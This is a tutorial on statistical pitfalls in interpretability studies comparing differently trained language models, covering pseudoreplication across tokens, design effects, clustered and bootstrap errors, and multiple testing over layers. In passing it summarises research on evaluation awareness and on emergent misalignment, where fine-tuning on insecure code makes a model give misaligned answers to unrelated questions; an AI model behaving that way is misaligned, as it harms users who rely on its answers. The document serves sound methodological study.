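# Statistical pitfalls in interpretability claims that compare differently trained models

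## What is claimed when the activations of two trained models are compared

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model rather than what it outputs. Many interpretability studies compare two language models that were trained differently. Researchers give both models the same texts, record the numbers each model computes while processing them (its activations), and look for a difference. They usually attribute any difference they find to the training, concluding that one method strengthened the model's internal representation of some property while another weakened it. Such results particularly interest safety researchers because a model's internal state may carry information that its answers do not, such as whether a prompt looks like a test.

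*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should treat conclusions of this kind as statistical inferences. Such a conclusion generalizes from a finite set of measurements to a larger population, and whether it holds depends on which population is meant.

### Tokens, layers, activations and probes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann's *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with an identifying number. The model turns each number into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind all modern large language models, the layers also add context to each vector. For example, the vector for "bat" may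 start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains that the vector at each position can draw on all earlier positions but not on later ones.

An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token. A 32-layer model processing a 50-token prompt produces 1,600 activations. Researchers can record each one, and a second pass over the same prompt gives the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

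Nobody can read such a vector by eye, so researchers use a probe, a simple classifier or direction that reads one property from activations. To build one, they collect activations for texts whose property they already know, say true and false statements, and fit a list of weights *w* so that the product *w·x* comes out high when the activation *x* belongs to a true statement and low when it belongs to a false one. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe of this sort that told true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using layer 12 of the small open model Llama-3-8B. Where the property belongs to a whole prompt, it is common to average over its tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which credits linear probes to Alain and Bengio's work of 2016, writes the score of prompt *i* as

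score(*i*) = (1/*nᵢ*) Σⱼ *w·xᵢⱼ*

where *xᵢⱼ* is the activation for the *j*-th of the prompt's *nᵢ* tokens.

A good probe score shows that a simple classifier can extract the information from a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Laubrock trained probes to tell human-written from AI-written German texts, and the probes did this well in every model. The models' own answers to the same question were often close to chance, and some ranked the texts the wrong way round.

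### The usual comparison

A recipe for training a model consists of the data, the objective, and settings such as the learning rate. A training run is one execution of a recipe. Two runs of the same recipe produce different models because the starting weights and the order of the training data are random. The training seed is the number that fixes these random choices. A checkpoint is the saved weights of a run at one moment, and the models that researchers download and probe are always checkpoints.

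Most comparisons concern fine-tuning, the further training that turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six methods of preference tuning, in which a model learns from judgments about which answers are better, to three open models. For every resulting model, they trained a probe at each layer to tell preferred from rejected answers, then used the layer with the best probe in their further analyses. They conclude that two of the methods, KTO and GRPO, make preferences easier to decode, and that two others, DPO and ORPO, make them harder to decode in two of the three model families. They attribute KTO's result to its objective, which penalises undesirable outputs more heavily. They mention no repeated training runs in the main text. Because the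 same method had inconsistent effects across families, they ask that researchers specify the base architecture and the layer when making claims.

The same pattern appears in work on evaluation awareness, a model's capacity to tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probe directions across the training stages of the open Olmo models, at whichever layer works best for the model. The directions from the three later stages are nearly identical (cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means identical), while the base model's direction is less similar, at 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.83 in the 32-billion one. The paper infers that post-training stabilises a direction that the base model already had.

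Researchers who score every layer must choose what to report. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports the average over all layers, the peak, and the depth of the peak. Laubrock also trained a probe at every layer, but reported the one at two thirds of the network's depth when comparing models. Analyzing components within layers produces many more scores to choose from. *Activations as Features* (2025) notes that Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so probing every head takes 1,024 probes.

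### Standard error, p-value, false positive, effect size

Suppose that one model's average probe score exceeds the other's by some amount. A fresh sample of prompts would have given a slightly different amount, and the standard error estimates how different. It is the spread one would expect among the averages if one repeated the study many times. Nobody has to repeat it, because

standard error = standard deviation / √*n*

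where *n* is the number of independent observations. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* works through a case with 36 blood-sugar readings and a standard deviation of 30: the formula gives 30/6 = 5, and 10,000 simulated repetitions of the study gave 5.01. Four times as many observations halve the standard error, provided that they really are independent.

Dividing the observed difference by its standard error gives a test statistic, here *z*. The p-value is the probability of a *z* at least this large if there were no real difference (the null hypothesis) and every other assumption behind the calculation held. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a result significant if the p-value is 0.05 or less. A false positive is a significant result where no real difference exists. With a threshold of 0.05, 5% of tests where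 there is no real difference will produce a false positive (Makin and Orban de Xivry, *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, 2019).

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value tests a whole set of assumptions at once. The set includes the null hypothesis and the assumption that nobody picked the analysis for presentation after looking at the results. A tiny p-value shows that something in the set is probably wrong, but it need not be the null hypothesis.

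Effect size is how large the difference is, often measured in standard deviations, and a p-value is a poor measure of it. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* compares two groups with means of 10 and 12 and a standard deviation of 5. The p-value is 0.65 with three observations per group and 0.000001 with 300, although the difference is the same.

### Observations inside observations

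The conclusion depends heavily on the sample size *n*, but what counts as *n* is not obvious when comparing activations. The data are nested, with tokens within prompts, layers within a model, checkpoints within a training run, and runs within a training recipe. Which level to count depends on the question being asked.

| One more … | tells researchers more about … |
|---|---|
| token in the same prompt | the score of that prompt |
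| prompt | how the same checkpoints behave on other prompts |
| layer of the same model | another stage of the same computation |
| checkpoint of the same run | how far the result depends on when training stopped |
| training run of the same recipe | what other models from that recipe would look like |

Prompts can also be nested in groups. Laubrock's 300 chat messages came from only 61 human originals, each with several AI-written counterparts, so Laubrock resampled whole groups of related texts instead of single messages. Researchers usually give both models the same prompts, so they can subtract one model's score from the other's for each prompt. This removes whatever makes a prompt score high in both models.

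A study can have many more checkpoints than independent training runs. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied four sizes of the Pythia models, with nine training seeds per size and 16 checkpoints per run, for a total of 576 checkpoints but only nine independent runs of each size. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) lists seven checkpoints of its main recipe but counts six independent runs, because one of the seven continues another's training.

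The choice of checkpoint can also affect the comparison. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared models with and without an extra early training phase, first at a single checkpoint and then averaged over the second half of training. On BLiMP, a test of grammatical knowledge, half of the 12 differences changed sign between the two. One gain of 2.93 points at the single checkpoint became a loss of 0.28 in the average. Scores on downstream tasks were much steadier, and none of their 12 differences changed sign, so how misleading a single checkpoint can be depends on the measure.

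### Two claims

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) separate statements about an artifact, meaning one particular trained model, from statements about the procedure that created it. The same distinction separates two claims that a comparison of models can involve. The checkpoint claim is that these two checkpoints differ, and the recipe claim is that the difference between their recipes causes the difference between the models.

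Write A(*s*) for the average score, over all prompts of the relevant kind, of the checkpoint that recipe A yields with training seed *s*, and B(*s*) for the same under recipe B. The checkpoint claim concerns A(*s₁*) − B(*s₂*) for the two seeds that somebody happened to use. The recipe claim concerns Ā − B̄, where the bars stand for averages over all the seeds that somebody could have used. The two quantities are related:

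A(*s₁*) − B(*s₂*) = (Ā − B̄) + [A(*s₁*) − Ā] − [B(*s₂*) − B̄]

The bracketed terms are the chance variation in the individual runs. A researcher with one run per recipe observes only the left-hand side. More prompts would make the measurement of that side more precise, but they could not separate the effect of the recipe from the chance variation.

The checkpoint claim therefore needs repetition only over prompts, not at higher levels such as training seeds. It needs statistics only to generalize to other prompts, since the activations for the study's own prompts can be read directly. This is often the right claim to make. Someone auditing a model before release wants to know about that model and has little use for information about the models other seeds would have produced. Trott calls this aim of describing an individual case idiographic, and contrasts it with the nomothetic aim of finding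 general rules, which is arguably the main aim of interpretability research.

Supporting the recipe claim requires several training runs of each recipe, as well as enough prompts to measure each run. The same problem arises in animal experiments. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) describes a researcher who wants to know whether male mice have heavier brains than female mice, and who weighs one brain of each sex five times. The ten measurements yield a p-value, but it is meaningless for that question because the study contains only one male and one female. The paper's rule of thumb is that "sample size is where you randomise". *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* (Reynolds, 2026) applies this rule to two cages of four mice, with one drug per cage, where the sample size is two, not eight. In model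 training, a recipe is assigned to a whole run, including all its tokens, layers and checkpoints. The run is therefore the unit of analysis, and *n* is the number of independent runs.

Repeated runs do not show which part of the training recipe mattered. Developers' published checkpoints usually differ in data, objective and length of training at once. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found that probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 between the base and the first fine-tuned checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B, and it describes its comparisons of this kind as "observational contrasts" that do not isolate any single training objective. To get a firmer answer, researchers have to train the models themselves. Laubrock fine-tuned one base model under five conditions that shared 20,000 conversations and differed only in a small set of added examples, with three seeds per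 condition.

A recipe also includes its base model, so a claim about a training method in general is broader than a claim about that method applied to one base. For the general claim, the unit of analysis is the model family. Laubrock's study of how post-training affects a model's answers had 18 comparisons, from six families and three collections of texts. The main test used the six family averages and gave a mean drop in sensitivity of 0.34, with a p-value of 0.012. A second analysis that drew its degrees of freedom from all 18 comparisons gave almost the same drop, 0.33, but a p-value of 0.003, which Laubrock considers probably too optimistic. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) reports an effect in all five of its pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, but similarly cautions that the result is "not a population estimate".

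### A running example

This example is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. A team fine-tunes one base model with two recipes, A and B, running each recipe once. Both models have 32 layers. The team feeds them the same 200 prompts of 50 tokens each, or 10,000 tokens in total, and applies a ready-made probe for some property at every layer. At the layer where the models differ most, the average probe score is 0.04 higher for recipe A than for recipe B.

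The team then subtracts B's score from A's for each token and finds that these differences have a standard deviation of 1. It treats every token as an independent observation, so it calculates a standard error of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. This gives *z* = 0.04/0.01 = 4 and a p-value of about 0.00006, and the team reports that recipe A strengthens the model's representation of the property. The effect is small, at 0.04 standard deviations, and the p-value is this low because *n* is 10,000.

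The calculation contains four errors:

- It counts tokens from the same prompt as separate observations, although they are correlated.
- It judges the result as if the team had run one test, when it had looked at 32 layers.
- It reports the gap at the peak layer, which the team chose because the gap was largest there, so that the figure of 0.04 is probably too high.
- It treats one training run per recipe as if it were a large sample of runs.

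The mistakes about tokens and layers weaken even the checkpoint claim. Having too few training runs undermines only the claim the team actually wrote, which is about recipe A.

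## Why tokens from one prompt are not separate observations

The team in the running example treated 10,000 token differences as 10,000 independent observations. Those differences would be independent only if knowing one did not help predict the next, which is rarely true in a language model. The tokens of a prompt share a topic, an author and a format, and each activation depends on the positions before it, so the same early words affect all the later activations. If recipe A's model scores higher than B's on one word of a prompt about tax law, it will probably score higher on the neighbouring words too. The fiftieth token of that prompt then adds less information than the first token of a new one. Counting every token as a full observation is pseudoreplication, the error of treating repeated measurements of one unit as independent units.

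### The design effect

Suppose there are *k* prompts of *m* tokens each, so that *n* = *km*. Every token difference has variance σ². Any two differences from the same prompt have correlation ρ, and differences from separate prompts are uncorrelated. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances in it. One prompt contributes *m* variances of σ² and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of ρσ², so the sum of its differences has variance

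*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ²[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Adding up *k* independent prompts multiplies this by *k*, and dividing the total by *n* to get the mean divides the variance by *n*². Since *km* = *n*,

variance of the mean = (σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance the mean would have if the tokens were independent. The second is the design effect, the factor by which correlation within groups multiplies that variance. Dividing *n* by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would estimate the mean with the same precision.

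With 50 tokens per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect in the running example is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 10,000 tokens carry about as much information as 926 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √10.8, from 0.01 to about 0.033. As a result, *z* falls from 4 to about 1.2, and the p-value rises from 0.00006 to about 0.22. The measured difference of 0.04 is therefore well within what chance could produce, even without considering the other layers or other training runs.

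| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error | *z* | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 4.0 | 0.00006 |
| 0.05 | 3.45 | 2,899 | 0.019 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 10.8 | 926 | 0.033 | 1.2 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 392 | 0.050 | 0.8 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 50 | 200 | 0.071 | 0.6 | 0.57 |

A correlation of just 0.065 would be enough to make the result non-significant. If the correlation were 0.2 and the two models did not differ, the team's original test would still produce a significant result about 55% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

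ρ is also the share of the variance that lies between prompts. With ρ = 0.2, the tokens in each prompt share a component with variance 0.2, and the remaining 0.8 varies from token to token. The mean of one 50-token prompt then has variance 0.2 + 0.8/50 = 0.216, and longer prompts shrink only the second term. Doubling the length to 100 tokens would reduce the correct standard error only from 0.033 to 0.032, while the naive one would fall to 0.007 and make the result look even stronger. Doubling the number of prompts instead would reduce the correct standard error to 0.023. The team would need about 520 prompts for a difference of 0.04 to become significant.

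The formula applies to any grouped data. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses it for safety benchmarks, whose prompts often come from a modest number of templates. With families of 25 prompts and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is 29% of the nominal one. Kaur also warns that the effective sample size is an approximation and usually not a whole number, so it should not be used in formulas that require a whole number of independent trials, such as the exact confidence interval for a proportion.

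### When the correlation fades with distance

Neighbouring tokens usually resemble each other more than distant ones do, so a single ρ for all pairs is a simplification. Researchers who work with time series often use another formula, which needs only the lag-1 autocorrelation ρ₁, the correlation between each value and the one before it. If the correlation shrinks by the same factor at every further step, values two steps apart correlate at ρ₁², values three steps apart at ρ₁³, and so on. In a long series these terms add up to a design effect of 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₁² + …) = (1 + ρ₁)/(1 − ρ₁), which gives

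effective sample size = *n*(1 − ρ₁)/(1 + ρ₁)

Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, applies this formula from climate research to chatbot conversations. In one worked example, a measure correlates with a label at 0.15 across 200 pairs of turns. If the turns were independent, the p-value would be 0.034. With a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.8, the effective sample size is about 22 and the p-value is 0.51.

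In a 50-token prompt, a ρ₁ of 0.2 gives a design effect of only 1.5, but a constant ρ of 0.2 gives 10.8, so the two correlations are not interchangeable. With ρ₁, the correlation practically vanishes after three tokens, while a constant ρ applies to all 1,225 pairs of tokens.

The time-series formula holds if the series is long, if its behaviour is the same throughout, and if the correlation fades geometrically to zero. For a series of only 50 tokens with a ρ₁ of 0.8, the formula is slightly off, giving a design effect of 9 when the exact value is 8.2. The error can be much larger if the correlation doesn't fade to zero, because the tokens of a prompt can share a constant offset. Suppose such an offset makes up 10% of the variance, and neighbouring tokens correlate at 0.6 once it is removed. Researchers who estimate ρ₁ separately within each sequence, as Schessl does, subtract the offset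 along with the sequence's mean, so they would calculate a design effect of 4. The true value would be about 8.5 for 50-token prompts and about 24 for 200-token prompts.

### Autocorrelation at different depths

Activations from the same text do share an offset of this kind. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured autocorrelation in five open models, from Pythia-160M to Gemma 2 9B. They took 500 text samples, centred and scaled the activations, and averaged the dot product between the last token's activation and the activation a given number of tokens earlier. In every model, deeper layers had higher autocorrelation at any given distance, though the ordering was noisier in Pythia. Autocorrelation died out within a few tokens in the shallowest layers, but in the deepest it levelled off and stayed level across the text. This plateau disappeared when they subtracted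 each sample's mean activation, and the remaining autocorrelation increased with depth only through roughly the first half of the network.

Token-level tests may exaggerate significance more in later layers. The measurements make this plausible, especially because the part that keeps growing in the last layers is the shared offset, which longer prompts cannot average away. If so, a plot of naive *z* scores by layer could rise with depth even though the two models differ equally at every layer.

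Published autocorrelations of whole activation vectors do not establish how strongly a probe's scores are correlated from token to token, because a probe reads a single direction. The whole-vector autocorrelation is an average of the autocorrelations along a set of perpendicular directions that span the activation space, weighted by variance. A direction that carries 1% of the variance can shift this average by at most 0.01. A probe's scores along that direction could be almost independent from token to token, or almost constant, and the published curve would look almost the same. The running example also concerns the difference between two models' scores, and subtraction removes any offset the models share.

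Cagnetta and Acevedo's data on individual features show that autocorrelation varies widely between directions. They used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a large number of more interpretable features, and counted how many consecutive tokens each feature stayed active for. In Gemma 2 2B, the average rose with depth from 1.1 tokens to 1.8. When they shuffled the tokens of each text, it stayed between 1.1 and 1.3, so the rise reflects the order of the tokens and not just how often features are active. But features in the same layer differed widely, and some lasted for tens of tokens. A probe for whether a prompt looks like a test probably resembles these long-lasting features, since the property belongs to the whole prompt, while a probe for parts of speech probably doesn't. Autocorrelation also doesn't always increase with depth. In a small five-layer transformer that they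 trained on artificial data, it was two to four times lower in the fourth layer than in the third.

Researchers can calculate the design effect for their own probe. If all prompts have the same length, it is *m*, the number of tokens per prompt, times the variance of the prompt means, divided by the variance of the individual token differences. In the running example, that is 50 × 0.216/1 = 10.8. Repeating the calculation at every layer shows whether the design effect grows with depth.

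### How much the correction changes in practice

Schessl's main study concerns conversation turns, not activations, but it illustrates how dependence between observations can affect a whole set of findings. It covers 202 conversations by five German-speaking users on four chatbot platforms, with 11,639 pairs of turns. Schessl calculated 66 measures for each pair and correlated them with labels for manipulative behaviour. The average lag-1 autocorrelation ranged from 0.06 in the least autocorrelated group of measures to 0.93 in the most autocorrelated group, running totals. For running totals, the 11,639 pairs are worth about 435 independent ones. When Schessl pooled all turns, 81 correlations were significant. Only 47 survived a correction that combined the time-series formula with resampling of whole conversations, so 42% failed.

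A correlation that fails the correction may still be real but too weak to detect in 202 conversations. Schessl therefore also tested both groups of findings on conversations set aside in advance. Of the findings that survived the correction, 57% replicated, compared with 30% of those that had been significant only in the pooled analysis. This is good evidence that the correction separates better findings from worse ones, although many of the survivors also failed to replicate. The 42% figure comes from one independent researcher's analysis of one corpus, and there is no reason to expect the same rate for activations. Leaving out any correction seems to be widespread, though. Schessl surveyed roughly 30 papers with turn-level statistics, and 26 of them made no correction.

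The size of the problem varies even between similar datasets. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks whose questions come in related groups, both naively and with a correction for the grouping. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into many languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Squaring these ratios gives design effects of about 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2. A researcher could not have predicted the difference between DROP and RACE-H from their format alone.

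Some interpretability researchers already use the prompt, rather than the answer, as the unit of analysis. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied why fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Nadaf identified a small set of activation directions associated with a reckless persona and removed them during fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Each percentage comes from 2,100 answers to only 83 prompts, and eight of those prompts account for 1,200 of the answers. Using the prompt as the unit, Nadaf gives a 95% confidence interval of 21.3% to 34.6% for the 27.7%. If the 2,100 answers were treated as independent, the interval would be about 25.8% to 29.6%, less than a third as wide. This effect is large enough to be convincing either way, but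 for smaller effects the choice of unit could change the conclusion.

### Attention heads in the same layer

Attention heads, like tokens, come in groups. Each head is part of a layer and carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. All heads in a layer receive the same input, so a model with 1,024 heads does not provide 1,024 independent observations.

In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) examined retrieval heads, which copy a needed fact from far back in the text, in four open models and tested whether certain weights are larger in these heads than in others. In LLaMA-2-7B they were larger by 0.47 standard deviations, and an ordinary t-test that treated every head as a separate observation gave a p-value of 0.000007. Bayram then shuffled the labels "retrieval" and "other" among the heads within each layer 10,000 times and compared the real gap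 with the shuffled gaps, which gave a p-value of 0.43. In OLMo-2-7B the gap was almost the same size, 0.50 standard deviations, but the shuffling test gave a p-value of 0.0001. Bayram concludes that the OLMo-2 effect is real and that the LLaMA-2 effect is a product of pseudoreplication.

However, shuffling labels within layers controls for differences between layers as well as for the similarity of heads within a layer. Every shuffled dataset has the same number of retrieval heads in each layer as the original. If retrieval heads sit mainly in layers where all heads have large weights, the shuffled data will also contain a gap, and the real gap will not stand out. This problem differs from the design effect, because correlation within groups makes an estimate less certain but does not bias it. Here the estimate mixes a difference between kinds of head with a difference between layers.

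In Bayram's data, layer differences seem to explain most of the LLaMA-2 result. After subtracting each layer's average, Bayram found a correlation between weight size and retrieval score of only 0.06 in LLaMA-2, against 0.18 in OLMo-2. The related LLaMA-3.1-8B had a gap of 0.07 and a p-value of 0.9998, so almost every shuffle produced a larger gap than the real labels. This would be very unlikely unless the layers rich in retrieval heads differed from the others. Correlation between heads in the same layer alone probably couldn't raise the p-value from 0.000007 to 0.43 either. That would take a design effect of roughly 32, the maximum for layers of 32 heads, reached only if all the heads in each layer were identical.

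So the contrast between LLaMA-2 and OLMo-2 is better evidence about where retrieval heads are located than about clustering. It also does not show that the two models differ, because the same underlying effect can produce a significant result in one model and a non-significant result in the other. Only a test of the difference between them could show that. Comparisons of token scores avoid the confusion between groups and effects as long as both models are given the same prompts, because then no kind of prompt can be more common for one model than for the other.

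### Averaging, pairing and resampling by prompt

The simplest correction is to reduce each prompt to one number. The team subtracts B's score from A's for every token, averages the differences within each prompt, and calculates the standard error from the 200 averages. The averages have a standard deviation of √0.216, or about 0.465, so the standard error is 0.465/√200, or about 0.033. This matches the design effect result, but doesn't require estimating ρ or assuming how the correlation fades. The individual tokens still contribute, since averaging over them makes each prompt's number more precise.

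Averaging over all of a prompt's tokens hides any property that varies within the prompt, such as a difference in how a model represents quoted and unquoted words. To study such a difference, the researcher should calculate the contrast inside each prompt and use it as that prompt's single value. A few extreme tokens can also dominate a mean. Cagnetta and Acevedo note that the first token of a text, and occasionally another, can have an activation ten to a hundred times larger than the rest, so it is sensible to leave such tokens out of both models' averages.

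Pairing, which means subtracting the two models' scores on identical prompts, often gains more precision than the other corrections lose. If both models' scores have variance σ² across prompts and correlate at *r*, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − *r*) per prompt, instead of 2σ² for two separate sets of prompts. For each of 75 prompts, Nadaf measured how strongly the first step of fine-tuning pushed the model towards a misaligned answer, once with insecure code and once with the same code presented as teaching material. The two measurements correlated at 0.99 across prompts, so pairing cut the variance roughly a hundredfold. The difference was only about 7% of the typical measurement, and an unpaired comparison would probably have missed it. The paired difference was positive in 69% of prompts (p ≈ 0.0001).

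If the two models split text into different tokens, or if each model writes its own answer, the researcher cannot subtract their scores token by token but can still pair their average scores for each prompt. Bayram, whose four models use different tokenizers, defined the test texts before tokenizing them and kept only those that fit every model's length limit. Pairing does not make the comparison more precise when the two models' scores are uncorrelated.

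Clustered standard errors keep every token in the analysis. For the difference *d* at token *i* of prompt *c*, with overall mean *d̄*, Miller's formula for paired data amounts to

standard error = (1/*n*) √( Σ*c* [ Σ*i* (*dᵢc* − *d̄*) ]² )

This method adds up the deviations from the mean within each prompt, squares each prompt's total, and sums the squares. Deviations in the same direction accumulate before the squaring, so the result reflects the correlation between tokens from the same prompt. When prompts are equally long, the result is practically the same as one computed from prompt averages. When their lengths differ, the two methods estimate different averages. An average over all tokens counts a 500-token prompt ten times as much as a 50-token one, while an average of prompt means counts them equally. Researchers should decide which average they want before seeing the results.

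The cluster bootstrap also works for quantities without a convenient formula, such as a difference in probe accuracy. The team draws 200 prompts at random from its 200, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all tokens from each drawn prompt and recalculates the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the standard deviation of the results estimates the standard error, and the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software that does this for benchmark scores. Drawing individual tokens instead of prompts would ignore the correlation within prompts and give the original 0.01 again.

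All these methods require the prompts themselves to be independent. If 200 prompts come from ten templates, or from paraphrases of a few originals as in Laubrock's data, the researcher has to average or resample by template or original. This may leave very few groups, which makes the methods unreliable. The spread between five groups is a poor guide to the spread between all possible groups, and clustered and bootstrap standard errors both tend to be too small. For a simple mean over five groups, the bootstrap standard error is about 11% too low on average, even before allowing for the uncertainty in the estimated spread.

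Burnat and Davidson (2026) faced this problem in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, which used 20 test items. They compared how the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-3-7B respond to prompts presented as part of a safety evaluation, and collected 840 answers from each version. Because 20 groups are barely enough for clustered standard errors, they based their main conclusions on tests with one value per item. As a check, they compared the clustered standard errors with a bootstrap over items. For refusals, the p-value for a difference between the versions was 0.050 with clustered standard errors, right at the usual threshold, and 0.062 with the bootstrap. For harmful answers, the bootstrap p-value was 0.18, although the effect had the same direction in 99.5% of the resampled datasets. Burnat and Davidson attribute this to the rarity of harmful answers,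 which makes the standard error unstable. One item produced 29 of the instruction-tuned model's 48 harmful answers, so the bootstrap results depended heavily on how often that item was drawn.

With so few groups, a sign-flip test on the group averages is often safer. If the two models do not differ, each group's average difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the test compares the observed mean with the means from every possible combination of signs. It does not require an estimate of the standard error, but five groups allow only 32 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, however many tokens each group contains.

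## Testing many layers at once

Averaging within prompts gives the team in the running example a sound test at any single layer. But the team looked at 32 layers and reported the largest gap. If the models differ at none of them and the 32 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at a threshold of 0.05 is

1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81

The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive among all the tests behind a claim. If 32 layers were each tested at the 5% level and the tests were perfectly correlated, all 32 would come out the same way and the rate would stay at 5%. The expected number of false positives is 1.6 whether the tests are independent or perfectly correlated, but perfectly correlated tests produce them all at once, with 32 in one study out of 20 and none in the others.

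The example's p-value at the peak layer is 0.22 after the team allows for correlated tokens, and correcting for the number of layers tested can only raise it. To illustrate the corrections, suppose instead that the team had used 1,000 prompts and again found a largest gap of 0.04. The standard error would be 0.465/√1,000, or about 0.0147, giving *z* = 2.7 and a p-value of 0.0065 for a single test. The table shows the p-value after correcting for picking the largest gap from 32 layers, assuming the same correlation between every pair of layers.

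| Correlation between layers | Chance of at least one false positive | Corrected p-value at the peak layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 52% | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 17% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.0065 |

### How strongly layers are correlated

The layers of a transformer are not independent, because each layer adds its output to the vector it received and passes on the sum. The activation at layer 20 still contains what the first 19 layers added. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports cosine similarities above 95% between some adjacent layers late in the network.

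*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) compares all pairs of layers in 16 language models and summarises their similarities with a formula for effective sample size in time series, using layers in place of time steps. Models with 7 billion or more parameters had 32 to 64 layers but an "effective depth" of only 1.15 to 2.30. Much of this reduction occurs simply because each layer adds its output to a running total. Even if the layers' outputs were all unrelated, the effective depth of an *L*-layer model would be 2*L*/(*L* + 1), which is always below 2.

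Testing 32 layers can produce more false positives than two independent tests would, even when the effective depth is two. Gahtan and colleagues warn that effective depth is not a true effective sample size. Even a true effective sample size would describe the precision of an average over layers, whereas the false positive rate depends on the maximum. With a constant correlation of 0.9, the formula gives an effective depth of 1.1, but the 17% false positive rate in the table is what nearly four independent tests would produce.

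The chance of a false positive across many layers depends on the correlation between their test results, which can be much weaker than the correlation between their activations. Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, measured this effect in Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. They trained probes at all 48 blocks of the model to find the parts of a protein that line a binding pocket. Then they shuffled the labels 100 times, refitting every probe each time. At least one block passed its 5% threshold in 68 to 71% of the shuffled datasets, depending on the group of proteins, compared with the 91% expected from 48 independent tests. The 48 blocks thus behaved like roughly 23 independent tests, perhaps because each refitted probe picks up some of its own noise.

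### Tests that are easy to overlook

The family of tests to correct for includes every test that could have produced the main result, whether or not the researchers report it. Suppose a team compares four models in pairs, tries five probes, and summarises each prompt in three ways (the last token, the mean and the maximum). With 32 layers, that makes 6 × 5 × 3 × 32 = 2,880 tests. If no models differed, an average of 144 would still be significant at the 0.05 level.

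The best of many candidates can score well by chance. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) scored 1,024 attention heads in Mistral-7B on how well their outputs reflect real differences in opinion between demographic groups. When Robbani shuffled the group labels, the best head still reached a correlation of 0.21 to 0.32 on average, depending on the kind of group.

Some studies correct for testing many brain regions or units but not for testing many layers. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) corrects for 416 brain regions, but separately for each pair of model layers. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) controls the family-wise error rate over groups of units within each layer. If a researcher applied this method at 5% to each of 32 layers,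 the bound on the error rate for the whole model would be 32 × 5% = 160%, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds 100%. According to the same paper, earlier work by Bykov and colleagues tested units one by one at 0.05 with no correction. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) is stricter and divides its threshold of 0.01 by the total number of tests, 120.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

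The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each layer needs a p-value of at most 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. It works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, however they are correlated. The peak layer's p-value of 0.0065 is above this threshold. Equivalently, multiplying it by 32 gives a corrected p-value of 0.21, which is above 0.05.

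Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer results. The researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/32, the next with 0.05/31, and so on, stopping at the first failure. In the example it stops immediately, because the smallest p-value fails the first comparison, which is the same as Bonferroni's.

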